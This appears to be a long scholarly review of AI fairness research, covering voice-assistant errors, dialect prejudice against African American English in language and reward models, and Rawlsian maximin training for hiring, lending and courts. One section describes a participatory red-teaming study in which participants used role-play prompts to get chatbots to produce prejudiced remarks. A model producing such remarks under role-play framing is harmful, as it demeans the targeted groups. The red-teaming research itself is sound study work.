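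Experiments with AI systems have mostly measured people's feelings instead of their performance. Some measure stigma consciousness, which is how much someone expects others to judge them by a stereotype. Others measure individual self-esteem, a person's view of their own worth, or collective self-esteem, their view of the groups they belong to and of how other people regard those groups. These can change separately, so someone may come to expect more prejudice from employers without thinking less of themselves.

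Murphy uses "stereotype threat" to mean the worry itself and treats lower performance as only one possible result. A commenter on the essay objected that this changes the original definition and makes the theory harder to refute. The definition affects what counts as evidence about AI. If worry is enough, a self-conscious user is already an example of stereotype threat, but if the term requires worse performance, researchers also have to measure how that user performs on a task.

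All these effects may matter morally even if none of them lowers a test score. Rawls counted the social bases of self-respect among the primary goods, and few people would think it acceptable for a product to humiliate its users, even if their performance did not suffer.

### Voice assistants that mishear

In the most relevant experiment, *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2023) tested whether a voice assistant's mistakes could affect people in a similar way to microaggressions. A microaggression is a small everyday slight, intended or not, that conveys hostility or disrespect towards people of colour. A common example is being asked to repeat oneself because of an accent or dialect.

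Researchers recruited 54 Black and 54 white Americans who often used voice technology. Each participant joined a video call and asked what seemed to be a new voice assistant for the news, the weather, a song or a timer. The researchers chose its replies from a script and played them in the voice of a woman speaking white American English.

Half the participants used an assistant scripted to get five of its fourteen replies wrong (about 36%), and the other half used one scripted to get one wrong (7%). The fourteen include replies to three warm-up requests. In the worse version, the assistant said three times that it had not understood, played Adele's "Hello" instead of Lionel Richie's, and set a timer for 13 seconds instead of 30.

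Black participants who had the worse assistant were more self-conscious than those who had the better one. They were also in a lower mood, and their individual and collective self-esteem were lower. White participants did not show this pattern. The ratings of the assistant itself illustrate the difference:

| Average rating of the assistant | 7% wrong | 36% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Black participants | 5.30 | 4.46 |
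| White participants | 4.77 | 5.06 |

The fall among Black participants is large, at about one standard deviation. The small rise among white participants was not statistically significant.

The errors were scripted, so they did not depend on how participants spoke. Black and white participants received the same number of errors but reacted differently. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers seek to reduce harm to multicultural users of voice assistants*, Wenzel says this is because Black people encounter miscommunication or racism more often, and these experiences build up.

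That explanation is consistent with *I don't think these devices are very culturally sensitive* (Mengesha, Sublewski and Tuennerman, 2021), in which African Americans described their experiences with voice technology. Participants felt that companies had not designed it with them in mind and that they had to change how they spoke to make it work. For someone with that history, "I didn't understand what you said" may sound like one more comment on their speech, while a white user may just think the device is broken.

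The experiment had about 27 people for each combination of race and error rate, so the size of the effects is uncertain. The researchers asked participants about their race but did not select people who spoke AAE. They based the higher error rate on an earlier test in which commercial speech recognisers had a word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. But a system can get one word wrong and still fulfil the request, so a word error rate of 35% does not mean that 35% of requests fail.

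The experiment's most important limitation for stereotype threat is that participants had no test to do. It gives good evidence that errors can increase self-consciousness, which is one step in the proposed chain of events, but it does not show whether self-consciousness would then lower someone's score in an interview or a lesson.

### People who deliberately elicited stereotypes

In red-teaming, people try to make an AI system misbehave so that its developers can fix the problem. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines how red-teaming for stereotypes affects the people those stereotypes target. The 20 participants were current or former students of regional universities in South Korea, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of prestigious universities in Seoul. The study is therefore about educational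 status, not race.

Each participant had up to 45 minutes to make a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini produce prejudiced remarks about people like them. One participant asked the chatbot to play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then mocks the tutor to a friend. Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

Distress and negative emotion both rose by about one standard deviation, and stigma consciousness rose by 0.7. Collective self-esteem fell by about half a standard deviation, which was barely statistically significant. Individual self-esteem fell by an estimated 0.27 or so, which was not statistically significant, but a drop that small could easily go undetected in a sample of 20.

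The study compared the same people before and after the task, with no control group. Some of the distress could have come from the effort, which participants rated at 8.4 out of 10, or from working under observation. A better comparison would have had other people from regional universities try to elicit prejudice against a different group. The task was also very different from ordinary use, because participants chose to provoke the chatbot and kept going until it complied.

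In interviews, participants also described benefits, and some felt they were protecting their community from harmful AI. This may help explain why the insults did not clearly lower their opinion of themselves, whereas Black participants in the voice experiment, who had expected the assistant to work, reported lower self-esteem. But this is only a guess, because the two experiments differed in many ways.

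### Stereotypes in stories nobody asked to be about race

A system can also produce stereotypes without being asked to. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 500,000 short texts from five models from 2023: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. They ran each of 100 prompts 1,000 times on every model. A typical prompt requested a story about an American star student who helps a struggling one, without mentioning race or gender. They then estimated the characters' likely race from their first names, using voter records in which people state their own race.

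Minority characters appeared far more often in subordinate roles than in powerful ones. Vassel, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms*, looked more closely at the 150,000 stories set in classrooms. "Maria", a name associated with Latina women, appeared in about 13,000 of them and was the struggling student in 93% of those. "Sarah", a name associated with white women, had that role less than a quarter of the time.

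Neither study had participants read the stories. Shieh and colleagues inferred the psychological harm from earlier experiments in which words associated with a race or gender seemed to change people's performance. They also suggested that such cues may be more powerful when readers do not notice them, which is hard to reconcile with the later meta-analysis, where blatant cues had larger effects.

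The counts are good evidence of how those five models portrayed people, although developers have since replaced all of them. They do not measure how reading about Maria would affect a Latina student's quiz score. Vassel and colleagues call for research on such effects. Appel and Weber review experiments that use stereotypes in the media as cues, and researchers could repeat these with stories written by a chatbot.

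Such work may be rare partly because counting outputs is easier than recruiting people. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (Smith, Thompson et al., 2026) reviewed 91 papers and found that research focuses heavily on the technical detection of bias.

### What maximin training would change

The voice experiment supports maximin training in one respect. If speech recognisers make more mistakes for Black users, and each mistake also bothers those users more, reducing those mistakes should do a lot of good. Lundgard's objection concerns accurate predictions that feel like stereotypes, but inaccurate systems can also make people feel worse about themselves, so keeping the average-loss model to avoid insulting people could increase the number who feel insulted.

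The experiment also shows why error rates are an incomplete measure. Suppose a failed request harms a Black user twice as much as a white user, and the system fails 20% of the time for both. Over a hundred requests, the Black user suffers 40 units of harm and the white user 20. Maximin on accuracy would treat the two groups as equally well off, while maximin on harm would give priority to Black users. Sen made the same objection to measuring resources, and the experiment gives it some support.

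Better prediction may not remove stereotypes from what a system writes. If 60% of the struggling students in the training stories are named Maria, the most accurate model of those stories will give that name a 60% probability when it writes about a struggling student. Worst-group training could give more weight to text by Latino writers, which might contain fewer such stories. But the loss would still reward the model for matching its training text, including any stereotypes in it.

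No study has shown that a model trained by a Rawlsian rule causes stereotype threat, strictly defined. Wenzel and colleagues used a scripted assistant, Kim and colleagues used commercial chatbots, and neither team measured test performance. Researchers could have Black students take a hard test using either a maximin-trained system or an average-loss one, and compare their scores. If the difference were 0.14 standard deviations, they would need about 800 students per system for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 27 students per system, as in the voice experiment, they would miss it more than nine times out of ten.

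## Bias against African American English in labels, rewards and judgments

Lundgard also worried about discourse inequality, in which listeners misunderstand or distrust some people because of how they speak. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which listeners judged a Black speaker less trustworthy and more criminal when the speaker gave an alibi in AAE.

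This is a serious problem for a worst-group accuracy rule. A model's accuracy is how often it agrees with the labels, the answers that developers treat as correct. People usually supply the labels, and if they are prejudiced against AAE, a model can become more accurate by copying their prejudice.

### A perfect score on prejudiced labels

Suppose that AAE speakers write 100 calm messages and annotators label 40 of them as angry. A model that copies the annotators scores 100% but misjudges 40 messages, while a model that correctly recognises every message as calm scores 60%. Maximin cannot correct this, because the first model already has perfect accuracy for AAE speakers when measured against the annotators' labels.

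Maximin can even make things worse than average-loss training would. Suppose the data contains 900 calm SAE messages, all correctly labeled, and 100 AAE messages that annotators labeled angry whenever they contained a swear word. One model ignores swearing and marks every message as calm. Its output differs from the labels on 40% of the AAE messages and none of the SAE ones, or 4% overall. Another model treats swearing as anger. It matches every AAE label but wrongly marks 5% of the SAE messages as angry, for an overall error rate of 4.5%. Average-loss training would select the first model, but maximin would select the second because its highest group error rate is 5% rather than 40%.

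Average-loss training picks the first model, which misjudges nobody. Maximin picks the second because its worst group has an error rate of 5% instead of 40%, but this model classifies 40 calm AAE speakers as angry. This illustrates the stronger claim in Lundgard's objection, that maximin training can cause new harms. The result depends on the minority being small, since average-loss training would also pick the second model if AAE made up more than about 11% of the messages. The example is also only arithmetic, and the studies below tested existing models and did not compare maximin with average-loss training.

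If a model classified AAE correctly, distributionally robust optimisation without group labels would give extra weight to the 40 mislabelled messages, as it does to garbled records.

### Anger in tweets from Los Angeles

In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested software that detects emotions in text. They scored 2.7 million tweets, posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014, for density of AAE features, such as habitual "be" or a missing "is". They then sampled 875 of the tweets, about half of which had a high density.

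Twelve annotators rated tweets in the sample for seven emotions, on a scale from 1 (absent) to 3 (strong). Three were Black and fluent in AAE, and the other nine did not speak it. The researchers used only the three Black annotators' ratings for the AAE-dense tweets and everyone's ratings for the rest. They called the results "silver" labels instead of the usual "gold" because such a small group cannot speak for a whole community.

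The main measure was the false positive rate for anger, the share of tweets without anger that a model marks as angry. For SpanEmo, a popular emotion model, this rate was 25% on the tweets with few or no AAE features and 60% on the AAE-dense ones. It also more than doubled for the three other models that performed reasonably well, including GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini also missed joy four times as often in AAE-dense tweets.

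For the 60% figure, the researchers counted SpanEmo as detecting an emotion at any score of 0.05 or above. This is a low threshold, and a higher one would probably reduce both rates. Besides differing in grammar, the AAE-dense tweets would tend to contain more profanity, because two of the features in the dialect score involve it. But the Black annotators read the same profanity and could tell when it was not angry. One or two of them rated each AAE-dense tweet, so some of the labels rest on a single person's reading.

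The annotators who did not speak AAE saw more disgust in AAE-dense tweets than the Black annotators did, but less anger, so they did not make quite the mistake in the example above. Profanity influenced their ratings more than it influenced the Black annotators' ratings, and it influenced the models' predictions in a similar way. On joy, anger and disgust, the four better models' predictions were closer to these annotators' ratings than to the Black annotators' ratings. A developer who tested the models only against these annotators' labels would therefore have thought the models better than they were.

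Even with good labels, a developer can miss bias by averaging over different kinds of error. Across all emotions, 33% of SpanEmo's detections were correct in the full sample and 35% in the AAE-dense tweets. It found 82% of the emotions present in the full sample and 79% in the AAE-dense tweets. These averages differ little because they combine false anger with other errors that were less common in AAE. Dividing errors by group and correct answer, as the "Rawls error rate" does, would work better here. AAE tweets without anger would then be a separate group, and maximin would give priority to reducing its 60% error rate.

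### Judging a speaker by dialect

Hofmann and colleagues produced the founding result on covert dialect prejudice in language models. They adapted the matched-guise technique, in which linguists play recordings of speech in two dialects and ask listeners what the speaker is like. They prompted models with a quoted sentence and a question about the person who said it, without mentioning race. One pair of sentences began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" in AAE and "I am so happy" in SAE. They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to words such as "intelligent" or "lazy" after each version.

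They ran this test on 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, using 2,019 AAE tweets with SAE translations and unrelated tweets in each variety. The adjectives that GPT-2 and two other older models associated most strongly with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". White American students had chosen the same three words for Black people in surveys in 1933 and 1951. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about Black people directly, its top words were all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant". Its top words for AAE speakers were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

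The models also matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. They linked AAE least with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. They also linked it strongly with singers, musicians and comedians, which fits another old stereotype, that of Black people as entertainers.

In two further experiments, the models decided hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said or written. The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports that the models convicted 68.7% of AAE defendants and 62.1% of SAE defendants. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over life in prison for 27.7% of AAE defendants and 22.8% of SAE defendants.

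These figures are good evidence that the models associated the dialect itself with crime. They are not estimates of how many people such a system would wrongly convict, because courts do not decide cases based on a tweet. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that a general dislike of non-standard English did not explain the stereotypes well.

The most important finding for the maximin debate is that larger models predicted AAE text better than smaller ones but had stronger covert stereotypes about its speakers. A developer who chose the model with the lowest loss on AAE would therefore have tended to choose one with stronger stereotypes. This shows that a model can predict a group's language well and still be biased against the group, although worst-group training might not have the same effect as increasing model size.

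One likely reason is that the web contains mockery of AAE as well as genuine AAE. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of "Mock Ebonics", which parodies Black speakers. A model that predicts such text well has learned the parody. Training with human feedback did not solve the problem. GPT-3.5, which had this training, described Black people much more favourably than its predecessor GPT-3, but its covert stereotypes were not significantly weaker.

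### Tests of newer models

Later studies have found similar prejudice in newer models, although its size varies a good deal. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits. When the models saw one tweet at a time, most differences between the dialects were small to moderate. One of the largest was in articulateness, where every model rated the SAE tweets 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations higher.

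The differences usually grew when the models received both versions together. In DeepSeek-V3 the average effect rose by about half, but some versions of Llama showed no consistent increase. The side-by-side test is closer to how an employer might use a model to rank applicants, so testing one text at a time could understate the problem.

Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. In side-by-side tests, this increased the bias in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. The paper presents this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' result, but in that study GPT-4 gave favourable answers about Black people as a group, whereas these models were rating a particular text with a dialect label attached. A model could easily have learned to describe Black people favourably and still rate a text lower when it is labelled as African American English.

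*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini on 15 pairs of AAE and SAE sentences. When Claude had to choose between software engineer and janitor, it chose janitor for 14 of the 15 AAE writers and 8 of the 15 SAE writers. It labeled 10 of the AAE writers and 3 of the SAE writers lazy. Phi-4 Mini chose janitor twice for each dialect.

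The researchers then tried several remedies. In the multi-agent remedy, one copy of the model wrote an answer, another looked for stereotypes in it, and a third revised it. A separate model scored all the answers for bias from 1 to 10. The table gives the average score for AAE minus the average for SAE, so a positive number means more bias in the answers about AAE writers.

| Model | No remedy | Told to be unbiased | Step-by-step reasoning | Multi-agent |
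|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.19 | 1.47 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

The multi-agent method gave the smallest gap for all three models, while step-by-step reasoning made Llama's gap worse. But the study is small, and the researchers call it exploratory. Some of the pairs are also poorly matched: one "SAE" sentence contains "ain't", and the AAE version of "I am exhausted" adds "as hell", which might lower a model's rating of the writer in any dialect. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude began to refuse some tasks, so part of its improvement came from not answering.

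Other evidence on reasoning is also mixed. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured implicit stereotypes on several topics, though not dialect. Reasoning cut the average bias score from 0.41 to 0.13 in GPT models and by a similar amount or more in Claude models, but made no significant difference in Gemini or Llama.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on 17,479 tweets in African American English (AAE) and their translations into Standard American English (SAE). The models labelled each text positive, negative or neutral, and the two versions received different labels in 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. Bad translations could explain some of these differences, so the researchers had the SAE versions translated back into AAE. In a smaller set that AAE speakers had checked,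 they kept only the texts whose label was the same after translation into SAE and back. For Gemma-3, this raised agreement between the AAE and SAE labels only from 85% to 87%, so translation does not seem to be the main cause in that model.

The newest model in these dialect tests is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The results show that the problem persisted after GPT-4, but they provide little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

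### Why max-min reward inherits the bias

Chatbot developers face another form of the label problem, because reward models learn from people's choices between answers. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and again after using a set of rules to translate the prompts and answers into AAE. On average, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often in AAE, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

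In one serious mistake, a reward model scored a refusal above an answer that gave out a PIN when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but did the opposite when the prompt left out "is". All 17 models also scored SAE answers above AAE ones, even when the prompt was in AAE.

Max-min training raises the reward of the group with the lowest reward, but it cannot detect errors in that reward. Suppose that AAE speakers would rate an answer 8 out of 10 in AAE and 6 in SAE, and that the reward model takes three points off anything in AAE. It then scores the two versions 5 and 6. If this group has the lowest reward, max-min training will switch the chatbot to SAE. The group's measured reward then rises from 5 to 6, although the rating its members would give falls from 8 to 6.

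However, the preference for SAE replies may not be prejudice. Many Black participants in the surveys and experiments described earlier also preferred a chatbot that spoke SAE, as Mire and colleagues acknowledge. The translated AAE may also have contributed, since students who spoke AAE had rated text produced by some of the translation rules as only moderately natural. When the researchers scored 2,365 texts that people had written in AAE alongside their SAE versions, slightly more models preferred the AAE than the SAE, though the comparison was imperfect because those texts had no prompts. The loss of accuracy is harder to excuse, because an AAE speaker who asks about a blood test wants good advice as much as anyone else does.

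Max-min training with a separate reward model for each group could avoid much of this if AAE speakers judged the answers themselves. But developers publish little about who their annotators are. If few of them speak AAE, the method cannot learn what AAE speakers want, and it will identify the lowest reward only among the groups that did supply judgments.

### When suggestions change the right answer

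Autocomplete can have a label problem too, because the correct answer is whatever the user types next, and suggestions can influence what people type. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking for leave. Some participants received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, and others wrote without them.

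The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 means identical. They affected the Indian writers more. A simple classifier correctly identified an email's country of origin 83% of the time when it was written without suggestions and 60% of the time when it was written with them. Indian participants who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, whereas those with suggestions tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. Better grammar does not explain the change, because the suggestions reduced errors by about as much for Americans as for Indians.

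The statistical tests on similarity compared thousands of pairs of texts from only 118 people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The study also concerned Indian writers and did not test AAE, so it is evidence only by analogy. But models that prefer SAE continuations could plausibly have the same effect on AAE speakers. After the AAE text "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

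Agarwal and colleagues' results also show how a worst-group rule could lead a developer to prioritize the wrong group. Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions in an average task and Americans 19%, so a developer who counted accepted suggestions would think the Americans were worse served. Yet the Indian participants more often had to edit the suggestions they accepted, and saved less time per suggestion. If the developer then retrained the keyboard on the finished texts, it would appear more accurate for Indian users partly because they had begun to write as it predicted.

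### Where a worst-group rule helps

A worst-group rule works best when the right answer does not depend on anyone's opinion of the speaker. Transcription is the clearest case, because which words someone said is a matter of fact. Speech recognisers make more mistakes for Black speakers, and Dorn and colleagues mention that Zoom's automatic captions are much less accurate for AAE. Using maximin to reduce these errors would directly reduce discourse inequality, since people cannot respond fairly to what someone said if the transcript is wrong. Hofmann and colleagues note that AAE speakers have had their words mistranscribed even in criminal cases.

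Transcripts are also labels. A transcriber who hears "she working" may write "she is working" out of habit, and a model that transcribes the speaker's actual words would then be marked wrong. This mistake is much easier to fix than a wrong label for anger, because someone who knows AAE can replay the recording and correct the transcript, while the annotators of an old tweet can only guess at its writer's mood.

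Text prediction also has fairly reliable labels if the developer tests it on messages that people wrote without suggestions. A keyboard that predicted those messages better would be less likely to push AAE speakers towards SAE, although some would want that in a work email. For emotion labels, the best available check is often to ask the person who wrote the message. Until developers have labels of that quality, giving the worst-served group more weight in training may only teach a model to misclassify that group's messages more consistently.

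## Worst-group rules in hiring, lending and court decisions

Even with perfect labels, accuracy is an odd measure of how much a system benefits someone seeking a job, a loan or release from jail. An accurate model helps a lender avoid bad loans, but an applicant may gain nothing from an accurate prediction that leads to a refusal.

A decision also depends on the rule applied to the prediction. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* explains that the model gives each person a score, such as a 70% chance of repaying, and a decision rule turns the score into a yes or a no. The simplest rule approves everyone above a cut-off. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* treats fairness as a property of the prediction and justice as a property of the principle for allocating the loans. On that view, applying maximin to accuracy addresses only the prediction.

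### Measuring what the applicant gets

*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) gives a formula for the second step. Let y be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if not, and let d be 1 if the lender approves the loan and 0 if not. Each of the four combinations has a value to the applicant, w_dy, which is positive for a benefit and negative for a harm. The applicant's utility is

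u = w_11·d·y + w_10·d·(1 − y) + w_01·(1 − d)·y + w_00·(1 − d)·(1 − y)

Three of the four terms are always zero, so the formula simply looks up the value of what happened. A group's expected utility is the average of u over its members, and maximin selects the decision rule π for which the lowest group average is highest:

max over π, min over s, of E[u | group s]

*First-See-Then-Design* (2026) describes a similar calculation from the point of view of a regulator who ranks decision rules by how they distribute utility across groups. It also allows the values to differ between groups. For example, a refused loan may do more damage to people without savings.

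This rule can pick a different model than worst-group accuracy would. Suppose 100 people from a minority apply for loans, of whom 40 would repay and 60 would default. For the borrower, a repaid loan is worth 1, a default is worth −0.5, and a refusal is worth 0.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants who would repay | 10 | 34 |
| Approved applicants who would default | 2 | 30 |
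| Accuracy for the minority | 68% | 64% |
| Total utility for the minority | 9 | 19 |

Suppose also that the majority does equally well under either model, and better than the minority on both measures. Worst-group accuracy then favours Model P, which gets most of its accuracy from refusing nearly everyone, while maximin on utility favours Model Q, which gives good loans to 24 more people.

The choice depends on the values used. If a default lowers the borrower's utility by more than about 0.86, Model P also gives higher utility. The lender's interests also differ from the applicants'. If the lender earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 3 on each default, it makes 4 on these applicants with Model P and loses 56 with Model Q.

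*A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) proposes asking the decision-maker and the people affected by its decisions what they value, then comparing the decision-maker's utility with a fairness score, which can be based on maximin. The comparison shows how much utility a lender, for example, would have to give up to help the worst-off group, but it does not resolve the conflict between utility and fairness.

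Group averages can also hide losses within the group. Model Q leaves 30 people with debts they cannot repay, but in the group's average, the benefits to others outweigh these losses. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) describes a similar design as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them. Treating each person as a separate group would be worse here. If we judge the models by what actually happens to each borrower, the worst-off person under either one is someone who defaults, so maximin would require lenders to refuse every loan.

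Expected utility is closer than accuracy to what Lundgard wanted, because the values can reflect how a decision affects someone's life. But the formula covers only the decision, so a courteous refusal and a humiliating one have the same value unless someone measures the difference.

### Results on income, credit and reoffending

Shah and colleagues' "Rawls classifier" uses error rates rather than utilities, and calculates them separately for people who should be approved and people who should be refused. It would select Model Q, whose worst error rate is 50%, because Model P wrongly refuses 75% of the minority applicants who would repay.

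This division matters in the best-known dispute about algorithms in court, which concerns COMPAS, an American tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly classified as high-risk.

Shah and colleagues tested three versions of their method on COMPAS and three other datasets, averaging the results over ten random splits of the data. The table shows roughly how much each version reduced the highest group error rate, compared first with an ordinary neural network and a standard way of correcting its decisions, and then with a method designed to equalise error rates between groups.

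| Data and prediction | People | Groups | Reduction against ordinary or corrected network | Reduction against equal-error method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income above $50,000 | 48,842 | Gender and race | 35–40% | 5–15% |
| Bank: client opens a term deposit | 45,211 | Age | 20–50% | Not reported |
| COMPAS: reoffending | 5,278 | Gender and race | Not reported | 5–15% |
| German credit: good or bad risk | 1,000 | Gender and age | Not reported | 35–50% |

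The improvement on the Adult data was much smaller when measured against the equal-error method, so a good part of the apparent gain depends on which method is used for comparison. The German result is impressive, but it comes from test sets of about 200 people, each divided into several groups. The gains were modest on COMPAS, the only criminal justice dataset.

The method also narrowed the gaps between groups, partly for a mathematical reason. Suppose the highest error rate is the wrongful refusal rate among minority applicants. Lowering the cut-off reduces that rate but also approves more people who will default. A developer following the rule keeps lowering the cut-off until some group's wrongful approval rate is equally high. Shah and colleagues prove that at least one group's wrongful refusal rate and at least one group's wrongful approval rate always tie for the highest, unless the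 classifier gives everyone the same answer.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues report that targeting worst-case performance does not necessarily improve parity between groups, although some studies found that it did. This is less of a problem for Rawls's theory than it may seem because, as Buijsman (2023) points out in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, the difference principle concerns how well the worst-off do in absolute terms, not how far behind they are.

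### Levelling down

A rule against gaps between groups can favor options that leave people worse off. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* gives the example of screening for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the eyes. Trained staff alone detect 90% of serious cases, while an algorithm would detect 97% in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else. The three-point gap counts against the algorithm under equality, but maximin favors it because detection in the worse-served group rises by seven points.

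Plain maximin permits levelling down, though it does not require it. Suppose an employer can choose between two hiring systems that each hire 20% of the qualified applicants from the worst-off group. The first also hires 20% of the qualified applicants from the other group, and the second hires 60%. Plain maximin treats the systems as equally good, so an employer could follow the rule, choose the first system, and turn away qualified people for no one's benefit.

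One remedy is the Pareto principle, which rejects any option if another would help some group without hurting any. Another is leximin, the lexical version of maximin. When options are tied for the worst-off group, leximin compares them by how the second worst-off group fares, then the third, and so on. Either remedy selects the second hiring system.

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) argues against equality with an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, which also shows how much the lexical step can matter. Ten people each need five units of medicine to survive, and there are 40 units. If everyone gets an equal share of four units, everyone dies. Maximin makes the same choice if the measure is units of medicine. If the measure is survival, plain maximin has no preference, because someone dies under every distribution, but leximin gives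 eight people the five units they need.

Shah and colleagues say that their classifier satisfies the Pareto principle, but their proof rules out only changes that would help every group at once. They show that the classifier minimises a weighted sum of the groups' error rates, and some of those weights can be zero. A group with zero weight could therefore have a needlessly high error rate without affecting the sum. Shah and colleagues mention the lexical version but do not adopt it, so a developer who uses their method should add a tie-break.

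Rawls probably did not want the lexical version of the difference principle applied person by person. *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) says that philosophers usually read the principle as leximin, whereas Rawls gave priority to the total or average benefit of a least-advantaged group that includes more than the very worst-off individuals. This reading fits the use of group averages in machine learning fairly well, but it also means that a system can satisfy the principle while doing badly for some people in the group.

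### A simulation in which men were the worst-off

The hiring experiment in *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* shows what can happen when accuracy determines who counts as worst-off. The data listed the experience, education, test scores, skills and internships of 1,500 invented candidates. To imitate discrimination, the simulation subtracted points from the hiring scores of women, non-binary people, poorer candidates and some ethnic groups. The penalties also affected the labels, so a model could be accurate by learning to discriminate.

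An ordinary random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learned that rejecting a woman was usually "correct" and reached 83.6% accuracy for women. Men had no penalty, so more of them were near the border between hiring and rejection, and accuracy for them was only 61.8%. A rule based on worst-group accuracy would therefore treat men as the group most in need of help.

The experiment compared two Rawlsian versions of the forest with the ordinary one. The first used the same trained model with a new cut-off, chosen to help the third of groups with the lowest accuracy while keeping at least 90% of the original overall accuracy. The second changed how the trees grew. The last column of the table shows the share of candidates hired from the lowest-accuracy groups.

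| Random forest | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Hired from lowest-accuracy groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74–75% | 61.8% | 22.5% |
| New cut-off | 73.3% | 63.9% | 33.4% |
| Changed training | 75.1% | 65.4% | About 23% |

The forest with the best worst-group accuracy barely changed who was hired. The paper prefers the new cut-off, which raised hiring in the "worst-off" groups by 48.7%, and says that it slightly reversed historical disadvantage. But the procedure chose those groups by the model's accuracy on them, so they included men, whose hiring rate rose by 17.3 percentage points. The 48.7% increase therefore does not show that the candidates the simulation penalised did better.

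The other headline figure, a 151.2% reduction in the "equity gap", also reflects a small change. The hiring rate for the lowest-accuracy groups went from one percentage point below that of the highest-accuracy groups to half a point above it. The larger effect was that the system hired more people from every group, raising the overall rate from 23.2% to 34.0%, which an employer with a fixed number of vacancies could not do.

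The simulation illustrates why Hashimoto and colleagues warned against using their method for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions. Group labels do not remove the danger, because the simulation had them and the accuracy measure still identified men as the worst-off group.

### Cut-offs that differ by race

The experiment's formula allows a separate cut-off for each group, but its published settings turn that option off, and a single cut-off of about 0.30 seems to have applied to everyone. The difference matters because "unequal treatment" can refer to the outcomes of groups or to the rules applied to individuals. Separate cut-offs can reduce the very unequal outcomes that a single cut-off can leave between groups, but they treat individuals differently because of their race. For example, if the cut-off is 0.4 for Black applicants and 0.5 for white applicants, a Black applicant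 with a score of 0.45 gets the job and a white applicant with the same score does not.

Separate cut-offs are appealing when the scores are biased. If prejudiced labels have lowered every Black applicant's score by 0.1, a cut-off of 0.4 for Black applicants requires the same true ability as a cut-off of 0.5 for white applicants. Using 0.4 for everyone would also correct the mistakes about Black applicants, but it would let in white applicants with less ability than the Black applicants who are accepted.

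American law largely rules out this option in hiring. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs for them, on the basis of race. A hiring model's score would probably count as a test score. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also forbids lenders to discriminate by race. In criminal cases, the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection is another obstacle. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the Supreme Court condemned the use of testimony that a defendant's race made him more likely to be violent.

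Title VII also covers unequal outcomes. If a practice disproportionately excludes a racial group, the employer must show that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, applicants can win if the employer refused an alternative that would have served its needs with less effect on the group. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but it did not repeal the statute, and applicants can still bring their own claims.

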